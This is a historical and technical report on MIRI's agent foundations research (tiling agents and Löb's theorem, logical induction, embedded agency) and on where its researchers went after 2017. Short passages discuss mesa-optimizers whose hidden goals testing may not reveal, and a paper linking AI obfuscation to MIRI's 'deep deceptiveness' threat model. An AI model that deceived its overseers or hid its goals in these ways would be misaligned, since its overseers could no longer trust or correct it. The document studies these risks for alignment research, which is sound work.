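# What carried over from MIRI's agent foundations research into alignment theory after 2023

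## Agent foundations at MIRI from 2013 to 2018, and how later links are counted

Agent foundations is a body of mathematical research on how an idealised agent should reason, make decisions, and trust itself or the agents it builds. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, developed it between 2013 and 2018 as part of its work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. MIRI's researchers thought the standard theories of rational behaviour failed for a machine that reasons about itself and is part of the world it acts on. They tried to repair those theories by studying simplified agents that they could prove theorems about.

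After 2023, several other theoretical programs developed in alignment research. Singular learning theory applies geometry to the statistics of neural networks. Researchers working on natural latents study when two different models of the same world must contain the same hidden variables. Computational mechanics, which comes from physics, describes what an optimal predictor must track. Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to provide AI systems with mathematical guarantees about their effects. How much these programs owe to MIRI depends on whether one traces people, problems, results or citations.

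MIRI published its program in December 2014, when *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced an overview paper and six supporting papers on topics ranging from decision theory to corrigibility (how to build a system that lets its makers correct it). The overview paper, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, put four topics under the heading of highly reliable agent designs: realistic world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and Vingean reflection (how an agent can reason about a successor smarter than itself). Shorter parts covered error tolerance and how to specify values. Little was known about how advanced AI systems would work, so the aim, according to MIRI's web page for the agenda, was to develop the basic concepts and theory most likely to help engineers later.

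The work began before it was called agent foundations. MIRI retitled the overview "Agent Foundations" in July 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda, on machine learning. From then on, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the research team would split its time about equally between the two agendas.

People now use "agent foundations" in two senses. The narrow sense is MIRI's own list of problems from 2014 and its restatement in 2018. The broad sense covers any attempt at a foundational theory of agency, by anyone and with any mathematics. The broad sense can't be used to trace influence, because it would count a new theory of agents as a continuation of MIRI's work even if its inventors had never heard of MIRI. This report therefore uses the narrow sense from here on.

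Three works are central to the program. The earliest is a series of papers on "tiling" agents, which began with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a rule for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which grew out of a series of online posts from 2018, organized the open problems around a single question.

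### Löb's theorem and the tiling problem

An AI system that can rewrite its own code should check before each rewrite that the new version will still serve the old version's goals, and the new version should be able to make the same check on its successor. An agent tiles if its decision rule approves the construction of a very similar agent, which approves another, and so on, like one tile repeated across a floor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original work. According to the forum announcement of their draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, it was refined at two MIRI workshops, one in November 2012 with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano and one in April 2013.

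The difficulty they met comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA can talk about its own proofs, because one can encode a proof as a number. Let □φ stand for the arithmetical sentence "there is a PA proof of φ". Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, states the theorem this way:

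> For any sentence φ, if PA proves (□φ → φ), then PA proves φ.

The formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves φ, then φ is true. Most mathematicians believe PA is reliable in this sense for every φ. Löb's theorem shows that PA can prove its own reliability about φ only if it also proves φ itself, in which case the assurance adds nothing. If φ is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that if PA proves its own consistency, it also proves a contradiction.

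The proof uses a sentence ψ, given by a standard self-reference construction, that PA proves equivalent to (□ψ → φ). So ψ amounts to "if I am provable, then φ". PA can check that a proof of ψ would give proofs of both (□ψ → φ) and □ψ, which together yield a proof of φ. Hence PA proves □ψ → □φ. By hypothesis PA also proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ. This is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ and therefore □ψ. From □ψ and □ψ → φ, it proves φ.

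Suppose an agent A₁ has a goal G and reasons in a formal theory T, such as PA. It takes an action only when it finds a proof in T that the action leads to G. It can build a successor A₂, which follows the same rule with the same theory T. To approve building A₂, A₁ would have to reason as follows.

1. A₁ can read A₂'s code. So T proves that if A₂ takes some action b, then A₂ has found a T-proof of "b leads to G".
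2. A₁ needs the conclusion that b does lead to G. Without it, building A₂ has no proof behind it.
3. To get from the existence of the proof to the truth of its conclusion, A₁ must use □φ → φ inside T, where φ is "b leads to G".
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves that step only if T already proves that b leads to G.

So A₁ would need its own proof in advance for every action that A₂ might take. This defeats the purpose of a successor, which is to deal with situations that the first agent cannot foresee. A₁ also cannot prove the step for all actions at once, because T would then prove that every action leads to G. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, prevents A₁ from approving even an exact copy of itself by this route.

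A partial workaround is to let each generation use a weaker theory than the one before. Let T₁ be PA with the added assumption that PA's proofs are reliable, let T₂ be T₁ with the added assumption that T₁'s proofs are reliable, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₂ can carry out step 3 for a successor that reasons in T₁, since it has the needed assumption as an axiom. The successor can do the same for an agent that reasons in PA, where the chain ends. An agent that starts at T₁₀₀ can therefore approve a chain of a hundred successors, but each can prove a little less than its parent, even though self-improvement is supposed to make agents more capable.

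Dropping the demand for a proof risks a different problem, the procrastination paradox, which Demski and Garrabrant discuss alongside the Löbian obstacle. Agents that trust their future selves without reason tend to be consistent but will put a task off forever, because they can always do it later. Demski and Garrabrant judged that the results available by then covered only limited kinds of decision procedure, such as agents that aim for a "good enough" threshold. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with the remark, made in 2013, that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically, though Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Löb's theorem also lets two programs that can read each other's code prove that they will cooperate.

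### Logical induction

An agent that acts only on proofs has no basis for acting when it lacks a proof, which is most of the time. Mathematicians, by contrast, consider some conjectures likely and others doubtful, and revise these opinions as related results come in. Probability theory is the natural tool for describing degrees of belief, but it fails here for a reason the statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1950.

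The standard axioms of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Because φ is a mathematical truth, it follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as it does from any other statement. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must then be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having computed a single digit. Philosophers call this assumption logical omniscience. It means that probability theory can represent uncertainty about coin tosses, but not uncertainty about calculations, which more thinking alone could resolve.

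Garrabrant and colleagues replaced the axioms with a market. Their framework has three parts:

- A deductive process releases a growing list of proved sentences. On day n it might hold every theorem of PA whose proof has at most n characters.
- The market sets a price between $0 and $1 for each sentence on each day. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 75 cents stands for a probability of 75%.
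- A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders each day. It has to do so in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps it takes on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

A trader exploits the market if it risks a limited sum but stands to gain without limit. More precisely, the trader's cash and shares are valued each day under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that respects the connectives "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the list so far, and these values, taken over all days, must have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) restated the criterion more briefly in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*.

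If a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it by buying one share a day. If the sentence enters the list of theorems on day t, the trader has by then risked at most about t/2 dollars, and every purchase from that day on brings a certain profit of 50 cents. A trader can also profit from sentences that never reach the list. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone, and the market sells φ at 20 cents and ψ at 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total, and once "φ or ψ" is on the list they are worth at least $10 in every surviving assignment, so the trader doesn't need an opinion about φ to profit.

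The criterion weakens an older one that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used in the 1920s and 1930s to defend ordinary probability. They argued that anyone who violates its rules will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a bookmaker who has proved one more theorem than you can always construct a Dutch book against you, so immunity requires logical omniscience. Garrabrant and colleagues ask for immunity only against bookmakers who compute their bets efficiently.

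The framework also requires a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, because some sentences are about the market itself. One example is "the price of this sentence today is under 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders gain by buying; otherwise it is false and they gain by selling. If traders could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the orders. When orders vary continuously, a trader who buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

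The main theorem is that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. The construction lists all polynomial-time traders, gives each one a range of budgets so that none can run up unlimited debts, and combines them into one large trader, giving later entries less and less weight. Each day the algorithm looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain only a negligible amount, and continuity guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader would exploit the market if any single trader did. Because these prices prevent it from doing so, no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

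#### A distant digit of π

For each n, the sentence "digit number A(n) of π is a 7" is quick to write down and settled in principle, but the function A grows so fast that the digits are soon too far out to compute. If no efficient method predicts these digits, so that one in ten of them is a 7 in any subsequence an efficient trader picks out, then the theorem on pseudorandom sequences implies that the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 10 cents as n grows.

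Suppose the market kept returning to a price of 5 cents. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait until the deductive process had settled the digit, and then buy the next. A thousand shares would cost $50, and about a hundred of them would pay $1 each, for $100. The trader never holds more than one unsettled share, so the risk stays limited while the profit grows for as long as the mispricing recurs. If the price kept returning to 15 cents, another trader could profit in the same way by selling. Neither trader can exploit a logical inductor like this, so the price has to settle at 10 cents. Once the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the sentence about it moves to $0 or $1.

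When logical claims follow a pattern, a logical inductor's prices reflect it before the individual claims are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but PA cannot prove this in general. The only way to check an output is to run the program, which may take astronomically long for large inputs. Yet from some day onward, the logical inductor's day-n price for the claim that the nth output is 0, 1 or 2 is close to $1.

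#### What the theorem does not give

All of these results hold in the limit. The theorem on digits of π does not guarantee that the price of any particular digit will be near 10 cents by any particular day, and no general timetable is possible. Suppose a program could announce, for each theorem, a day after which its price stays above 99 cents, and do the same for every other threshold below a dollar. One could then test whether any sentence is a theorem by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and the other for a day after the announced one when the price is not above the threshold. The price of an unprovable sentence stays away from $1 in the limit, so one of the searches would always succeed. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can produce such a timetable.

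Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are not for practical use. They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which nobody can run but whose idea of weighting many experts by their record and simplicity is common in machine learning. Users also cannot direct the algorithm to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

The case for the criterion is that many desirable properties follow from it. *Logical Induction* (2016) lists seventeen properties that philosophers and logicians have wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The algorithm is designed for two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and ten more follow. That is impressive for one definition, although several of the ten hold only asymptotically, and *Logical Induction* acknowledges that readers may disagree about how well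 the algorithm achieves them. The algorithm lacks efficiency and the ability to focus on relevant questions. Another property is that belief in a general law should approach certainty as one sees all its instances, but no computable method can achieve this if its beliefs become consistent in the limit.

One of the ten bears on tiling. A logical inductor comes to trust its future prices over its present ones, a kind of self-trust that proof-based systems cannot fully have. But a logical inductor only sets prices and does not act or build successors, so its self-trust does not determine which successor an agent should build.

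### Embedded agency

By 2018 MIRI had partial results on several problems but no very clear account of why they belonged together. Demski and Garrabrant gave one by contrasting two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. The game is separate from him, and he affects it only through the controller. He can hold every possible version of it in mind and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives in the real world. She is part of the environment she is trying to change, is smaller than it, can alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

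There is a good theory of agents like Alexei, which are separate from their environments. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so it is not part of any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and all others embedded, and they divide the missing theory of embedded agents into four parts. Three correspond to topics in the 2014 agenda, while the fourth, subsystem alignment, had no heading of its own there.

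**Decision theory.** A dualistic agent chooses by comparing what would happen under each action. An embedded agent that knows its own program may be able to prove which action it will take, and then the other actions are logically impossible. The five-and-ten problem shows what can go wrong. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y", with x larger than y. It takes the five if it finds such a proof and the ten otherwise.

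Let P be the statement "if I take the five I get $5, and if I take the ten I get $0". If P had a proof, the agent would find it, given enough time, and take the five. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because the agent does not take the ten and in logic a false condition implies anything. The agent's formal system can therefore verify that a proof of P would make P true. By Löb's theorem, it follows that P has a proof, so an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. No human would do this, and Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real AI systems to either. They use the example to show that nobody has a satisfactory account of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that is part of the world.

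**Embedded world models.** A world model describes how actions change the environment and what the agent then observes. Most guarantees about learning from evidence assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the agent considers. An agent that is contained in the world and smaller than it cannot in general satisfy this assumption, because a complete hypothesis about the world would include a complete description of the agent.

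Some guarantees for a Bayesian learner hold even when none of its hypotheses is true. If it gives a hypothesis prior probability p, its total prediction loss exceeds that of the hypothesis by at most log(1/p). Other guarantees fail. Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads one time in three or two times in three. Each toss doubles or halves the odds between them. After a run with twenty more heads than tails, the learner favours the false second hypothesis by a million to one. Tails will eventually catch up and the odds will swing the other way, and these swings will continue forever. If the learner also considered the hypothesis that the coin is fair, it would settle on the truth.

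Demski and Garrabrant note that without realizability, a learner may also be badly calibrated or may misestimate latent variables, which a model uses to explain observations but which are not observed directly. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions, as opposed to its predictions, all assume realizability. Reflective oracles were MIRI's answer for one special case, agents that must model each other. Logical induction also belongs under this heading, as an early attempt at a theory for reasoners that cannot work out all the consequences of their beliefs.

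In **robust delegation**, an agent hands its goals to a successor more capable than itself. In tiling, that successor is a later version of the same agent. A driver who plans a route through an unfamiliar city without planning each turn of the wheel trusts a future self in this way. The Löbian obstacle makes it hard to give a formal account of that trust.

Delegation also fails when the successor pursues an imperfect measure of what its maker wanted, because strong optimisation favours actions that the measure overrates. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed a partial remedy in 2015, the quantilizer. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, on which the measure is wrong by at most c on average, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction f of that distribution instead of taking the single best action. The expected overestimate is then at most c/f. If c is 0.01, choosing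 from the best tenth gives a bound of 0.1, and choosing from the best hundredth gives a bound of 1. Lowering f therefore improves the expected score but weakens the guarantee. Quantilizers also do not seem to tile, since nothing in the rule gives an agent a reason to build another quantilizer.

**Subsystem alignment**, the last part, concerns conflict inside an agent. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find a program that is itself running a search, and the two searches may have different targets. Demski and Garrabrant, following other researchers, call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Their example is evolution, which can be seen as a search for reproductive fitness. It produced humans, who want many different things, and some of them understand evolution well enough to work against it.

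Testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose a program should print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and we can watch the output but don't understand the code. Among programs of length L that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of L. There is therefore no general way to calculate from L how long we would have to watch a program to be sure it is safe.

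Demski and Garrabrant anticipate the complaint that nobody will ever run these models. They compare themselves to a theorist who studies an abstract machine to understand something that will also matter for practical ones. They worry that engineers may build powerful systems with the wrong basic concepts, but they do not claim that particular puzzles correspond to particular failures of future AI systems. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the program hard to judge. An engineering method succeeds when people use it, whereas a concept can succeed by changing which questions later researchers ask, even if they never state one of MIRI's theorems or remember where the questions came from.

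### Three kinds of link

For that reason one has to count continuity between MIRI and a newer program in more than one way.

A *personnel link* exists when someone who was on MIRI's staff, was a MIRI research associate or co-wrote a MIRI paper now works in a newer program, advises it or writes papers with its members. Attending a MIRI workshop does not count. Since MIRI put policy and communication ahead of research in 2023, its researchers' later careers are an obvious way for its ideas to spread. But researchers may change subject when they change employer, so a personnel link alone does not show that a program's ideas came from MIRI.

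A *problem link* exists where a newer program tries to answer a question that agent foundations also posed, whether or not anyone cites the earlier statement. This kind of link takes the most judgement, because two mathematical problems are seldom identical and some of MIRI's problems predate it. Good wrote about logical omniscience in 1950, and the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer published on the "grain of truth", game theory's version of realizability, in 1993. Two research programs may therefore share a problem because both inherited it from older literature, so a problem link is weak evidence of influence unless something else supports it.

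A *citation link* is an entry in a newer paper's reference list for a work by MIRI. This report counts citations of the three works separately from citations of other MIRI work. Citations of either the posts or the paper version of "Embedded Agency" count toward the three, as do citations of later papers in the tiling series. Anyone can verify citation links, but they miss a good deal in a field whose members often publish on forums and talk to each other constantly.

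A *reference-list check* finds citation links by reading a paper's whole reference list and recording any of the three works, any other MIRI work, and any cited author with a past MIRI affiliation. The record includes the paper's version, because reference lists change between a first draft and publication. "Embedded Agency" can serve as a trial. Its list contains "Logical Induction", the 2013 tiling paper, five other technical reports or notes with MIRI's imprint, and many blog and forum posts. A search for the word "MIRI" alone would miss much of the rest, such as a paper on Goodhart's law that Garrabrant wrote with David Manheim.

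A paper can have one kind of link to MIRI's research without the others. In a hypothetical case, two statisticians publish a paper in 2025 on prediction when every available model is wrong. They have in mind an AI system much smaller than its surroundings, and they prove a bound on their method's error that holds even though the true process is not among its hypotheses. This is the realizability problem, so the paper has a problem link. It has no citation link, because all forty of its references are to statisticians and economists, and no personnel link, because neither author has ever been involved with MIRI. If the second author had been a MIRI research associate in 2016, the paper would have a personnel link, though it would still cite no MIRI work. If instead a referee had asked for a sentence on AI safety and the statisticians had responded by citing "Embedded Agency" in the introduction,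 the paper would have a citation link to one of the three works, but its mathematics would be the same.

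## Where MIRI's agent foundations researchers went

MIRI changed direction several times after 2016, and its researchers' careers follow those changes fairly closely. Its plan to split the team between agent foundations and machine learning lasted about a year. MIRI then put most of its hopes in a programming-heavy project that it kept private, lost faith in that project in 2020, and turned to policy and communications in 2023. The agent foundations team continued until the end of June 2024.

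### The turn to engineering

Jessica Taylor, who had led the machine learning agenda, and Patrick LaVictoire left MIRI in mid-2017. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported their departures and named four new full-time researchers: Herreshoff, Benson-Tilsen, Demski and Sam Eisenstat. Herreshoff had co-written the first tiling paper, Benson-Tilsen had collaborated on "Logical Induction" from outside MIRI, and Demski had attended a MIRI workshop as early as 2012. Eisenstat had done research in mathematical logic at university and, like Herreshoff, came from Google, as MIRI (2017) had announced in March.

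According to MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018), the machine learning agenda had proved less obviously tractable than the organisation's other research, and the people working on it had moved on amicably. MIRI also rated its own public research from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). World models, which includes logical induction, got a 5 for both 2015 and 2016 and a 2 for 2017. Decision theory got a 3 every year. Robust delegation got a 4 for 2017, when MIRI had predicted a 1, and MIRI reported significant progress on tiling. A research group's ratings of itself deserve some suspicion, but these don't suggest that agent foundations had stopped making progress when MIRI began looking at other research directions.

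MIRI's new research grew out of ideas that Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein each had, and Fallenstein had begun a predecessor of the project around 2015. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) describes the new research's main aim as a new foundation for optimisation. Today's AI systems come from gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network in many small steps to reduce its errors, so nobody designs the resulting system in detail. MIRI wanted an alternative that would be understandable from the start. Its staff wrote software, much of it in Haskell, to test their intuitions about how such a system could work.

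Soares presented this as a new approach to the old problem, and warned that readers bored by logical inductors would probably be bored by the new work too. Both lines of research aimed at what Soares called deconfusion, being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Soares gave the example of infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can think about clearly, because Georg Cantor and others have since worked out the concepts.

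The new work was attractive in practice because more people could do it. Agent foundations had needed what Soares called a relatively atypical breed of mathematician, while good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new project. MIRI also had the money to hire them. It raised about $5.8 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42% of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency. MIRI's spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to over $7.4 million in 2020, though the 2020 figure includes the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic.

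MIRI published very little about the project. From early 2017 it increasingly kept results private, and by late 2018 this was the default. The policy also covered agent foundations. In 2018 Soares said he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else, and promised a paper soon, or at least eventually.

This secrecy makes MIRI's influence harder to trace. Later researchers cannot cite a theorem that MIRI kept private, so whatever MIRI learned in private after 2017 could reach a newer program only through someone who had been there. It is therefore worth looking closely at where MIRI's researchers went, and a recent paper may draw on MIRI's work even if it cites little of it.

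### MIRI's verdict in 2020

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares, by then executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because they thought human-level AI might arrive before research at this pace could affect how anyone built it. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory.

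Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project and others explored new ideas. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) said more mildly that the organisation was scaling back the work and looking for "new angles of attack".

The verdict covered the research begun in 2017, not agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI said its most interesting public work of the year was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, both of which continue the agent foundations program.

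A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the environment could be, and each cell holds the world that results from the two. One can write the same situation as many tables, for example by treating a driver as the agent and the car as part of the environment, or by treating driver and car together as the agent facing the road. Dualistic models such as AIXI fix the boundary between agent and environment in advance, whereas in Garrabrant's tables it depends on how one divides up the situation. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is a theory of reasoning for agents whose hypotheses may all be false.

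At the end of 2020, agent foundations research was still producing new mathematics, but MIRI's leaders had not considered it their main hope for some years. When their preferred project failed, they did not return to agent foundations.

### The end of the team

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a more promising plan. In 2023 it decided to focus on persuading governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans, and to use public communication to support that effort. It announced this strategy in January 2024. Research remained a priority, but a lower one.

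In its June 2024 newsletter, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within MIRI, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in the time available. Before deciding that it was best to part, MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella, with its own restricted funds, as they had done with the forecasting project AI Impacts.

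MIRI praised the team's work and gave lack of time as its reason for closing the team. Nobody there argued that the Löbian obstacle was the wrong problem or that someone else had solved it. The same reasoning would count against any theory that needs decades to become useful, so the closure is poor evidence that the newer programs had overtaken agent foundations.

Demski gave a departing researcher's account of the break in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, posted on August 8, 2024, after a little over a month out of work. Demski wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. Discussions about its future had taken up much of Demski's research time in the first half of the year, and Demski had then applied for grants and looked for a job. People inside and outside MIRI had advised Demski to continue much the same research, and Demski planned to do so, with tiling as the main subject.

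Demski had come to dislike the secrecy. People at MIRI had always had the idea that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but it was unclear to Demski what. Demski also thought that private research went more slowly because it lacked outside feedback, but noted that some people at MIRI believed the opposite. From then on, Demski hoped to publish more and hold research calls in public.

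Money was a problem for about a year. Demski set out the details in a request for $144,000 on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. The sum would cover a year's salary, at 60% of what Demski could earn elsewhere, and $19,200 for health insurance. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a regular supporter of alignment research, had paid $10,000 early on but then turned down the main application. Readers pledged about $2,000 a month. A private donor eventually offered support, but finding a suitable way to transfer the money took about six months and required lawyers.

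Demski took on four students through AI Safety Camp, a part-time program that ran from January to April 2025. *Seeking Collaborators*, the call for applicants, asked for ten hours a week and said Demski was not being paid to run the project. The students helped improve Demski's latest paper. Apart from such students, Demski knew of nobody still working on tiling.

Demski attributed this partly to the same worry that had motivated MIRI's leaders. The Manifund request acknowledges that progress has been slow, that many people expect superintelligence within a few years, and that research this abstract often takes decades to find an application. It responds that more people could speed up the work considerably and that AI might soon help.

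### Fourteen researchers

"Logical Induction", "Embedded Agency" and the first tiling paper had eight authors in total. The table lists these eight first, then six colleagues who worked on closely related problems. The last column covers the four newer programs: singular learning theory, natural latents, computational mechanics and guaranteed safe AI.

| Person | Role at MIRI and years | Latest post found | Tie to a newer program |
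|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | Research staff, by 2016 to June 2024 | Independent researcher (2024) | Not found |
| Abram Demski | Research staff, 2017 to June 2024 | Research scientist at AFFINE | Not found |
| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Research staff from June 2017; end date not found | Berkeley Genomics Project (2025) | Not found |
| Andrew Critch | Research fellow in 2016; full dates not found | Co-founder of Encultured AI (2022) | Not found |
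| Nate Soares | Staff since 2014; executive director, then president | President of MIRI | Not found |
| Jessica Taylor | Research fellow, by 2015 to mid-2017 | Not found | Not found |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founder, since 2000 | MIRI | Not found |
| Marcello Herreshoff | Co-author in 2013; research fellow from 2017; end date not found | Not found | Not found |
| Benya Fallenstein | Research staff from 2014; end date not found | Not found | Not found |
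| Patrick LaVictoire | Research staff until mid-2017 | Not found | Not found |
| Sam Eisenstat | Research fellow from 2017; end date not found | Not found | Not found; own theory is close to natural latents |
| Evan Hubinger | Researcher in 2020; full dates not found | Anthropic (from 2023) | Adviser to Timaeus |
| Vanessa Kosoy | Research associate; dates not found | Head of the research group CORAL (2025) | Not found |
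| Paul Christiano | Co-author of early papers; workshop participant in 2012 | Head of AI safety, US AI Safety Institute (2024) | Not found |

MIRI's website is an unreliable record of departures. In December 2024 its *Our Team* page still listed Garrabrant and Demski as full-time staff, half a year after they had left, and also listed Fallenstein and Benson-Tilsen. *Sam Eisenstat*, a short MIRI profile in the present tense, was still online in August 2026, but neither page proves that someone still worked there. Outside records help a little for earlier years. The 2016 annual review of the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, described Taylor and Fallenstein as MIRI research fellows. That year they presented a solution to the grain of truth problem with Jan Leike.

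None of the fourteen appears to have joined one of the four newer programs, but Hubinger, whose main job is at the AI company Anthropic, advises a group in one of them. That group, Timaeus, brought singular learning theory into alignment. Hubinger belonged to a later generation at MIRI and was the lead author of the 2019 paper that introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", which Demski and Garrabrant use in their account of subsystem alignment. At MIRI in 2020, Hubinger mainly compared proposals for making machine learning systems safe, so even this link is through someone whose own research was not closely related to Löb's theorem or logical induction.

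Five of the fourteen researchers continued to develop their own theory. Garrabrant and Demski left MIRI to do so, and Kosoy has built a research group around infra-Bayesianism and related work. Eisenstat has developed condensation, a theory of how to organise information into concepts. Taylor has no current post in the table but recently co-wrote a paper on agents that must model each other, which was also the subject of Taylor's 2016 result with Fallenstein and Leike.

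Another five had moved away from theory by their latest known post. Soares and Yudkowsky stayed at MIRI and now spend their time warning the public and policymakers about AI. Benson-Tilsen works on human genetics, Critch co-founded a company, and Christiano took a government post. "Left theory" is only a rough label for Critch and Christiano, since Critch's version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources came out in 2019, and Christiano had earlier founded the Alignment Research Center, which works on a different kind of alignment theory.

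No later position was found for the remaining three researchers, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and LaVictoire. Even if all three had joined newer programs, the number of researchers with a link to those programs would rise from one to four, still a minority.

The definition of a personnel link excludes people who only advised MIRI, which affects the result slightly. MIRI's team page lists the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Steve Omohundro as advisers, and both later co-wrote the main paper on guaranteed safe AI. Counting them would make that program look closer to MIRI, but Russell is one of the best-known AI researchers and has advised many organisations, so the connection would be weak evidence of where the program's ideas came from.

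The people who knew agent foundations best either kept working on it or stopped doing theory, so hiring explains very little of whatever the newer programs took from it. Any of their ideas that reached those programs did so mostly through publications, forum posts and conversation.

### Conferences and fellowships

Much of that conversation takes place at a few events and training programs. ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, first met in Berkeley in late summer 2024, about two months after MIRI's team broke up. The announced speakers included Garrabrant and Kosoy, as well as Daniel Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, who work on singular learning theory, Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who apply computational mechanics to neural networks, and John Wentworth, who developed natural latents. Speaking at the same conference doesn't make their theories related, but it gave the leading figures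 of three newer programs at least one easy opportunity to hear about agent foundations from people who had built it and to describe their own work to them.

The 2025 conference, called Odyssey, accepted a paper by Matt Farr and colleagues. Groundless, the group that produced the paper, describes it on its *Research* page as an attempt to connect findings on obfuscation in current AI systems with some of MIRI's more pessimistic threat models. One of these is "deep deceptiveness", the worry that a system could come to deceive people even though no part of it is recognisably about deception. Such arguments belong to MIRI's general case about AI risk and are not among the problems on its 2014 or 2018 lists. The paper is therefore evidence that theorists still discuss MIRI's warnings, but it is little evidence about the influence of MIRI's mathematics.

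The conference organisers also run the Iliad Intensive, an alignment course for people with a strong mathematical background. Newcomers can learn several of these theories together there, whereas an earlier generation would have had to attend a MIRI workshop.

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a fellowship that pairs researchers from other sciences with mentors in alignment. Demski has been one of the mentors. Shai and Riechers were PIBBSS affiliates when they did their early work on transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They had come from neuroscience and physics, and PIBBSS exists to encourage moves like theirs. MIRI was looking for an unusual sort of mathematician and would probably have missed both researchers.

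MATS, a larger fellowship, gives people new to alignment research several months of supervision by an established researcher. Its 2022 mentors included Hubinger, then a MIRI researcher, and Wentworth, who originated natural latents. Demski had also mentored there. He applied again for 2025 and was not accepted, but later returned with at least two projects.

Demski's interests have shifted, as the descriptions of these projects show. The project on one MATS page, *Abram Demski*, starts from an agent that has to trust itself. Applicants should preferably know updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it received any evidence. This project is close to the original tiling problem. On another MATS page, also titled *Abram Demski*, he has made perfecting decision theory a lower priority, in favour of a model somewhat closer to what happens at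 leading AI companies.

The newer project uses two logical inductors, one representing the progress of human science and philosophy and the other the progress of an AI system. The question is when the human inductor should trust the AI one. Unlike an agent and its successor in the tiling problem, the two may have learned different things in different ways. People need some reason to rely on a system whose conclusions they can't check one by one.

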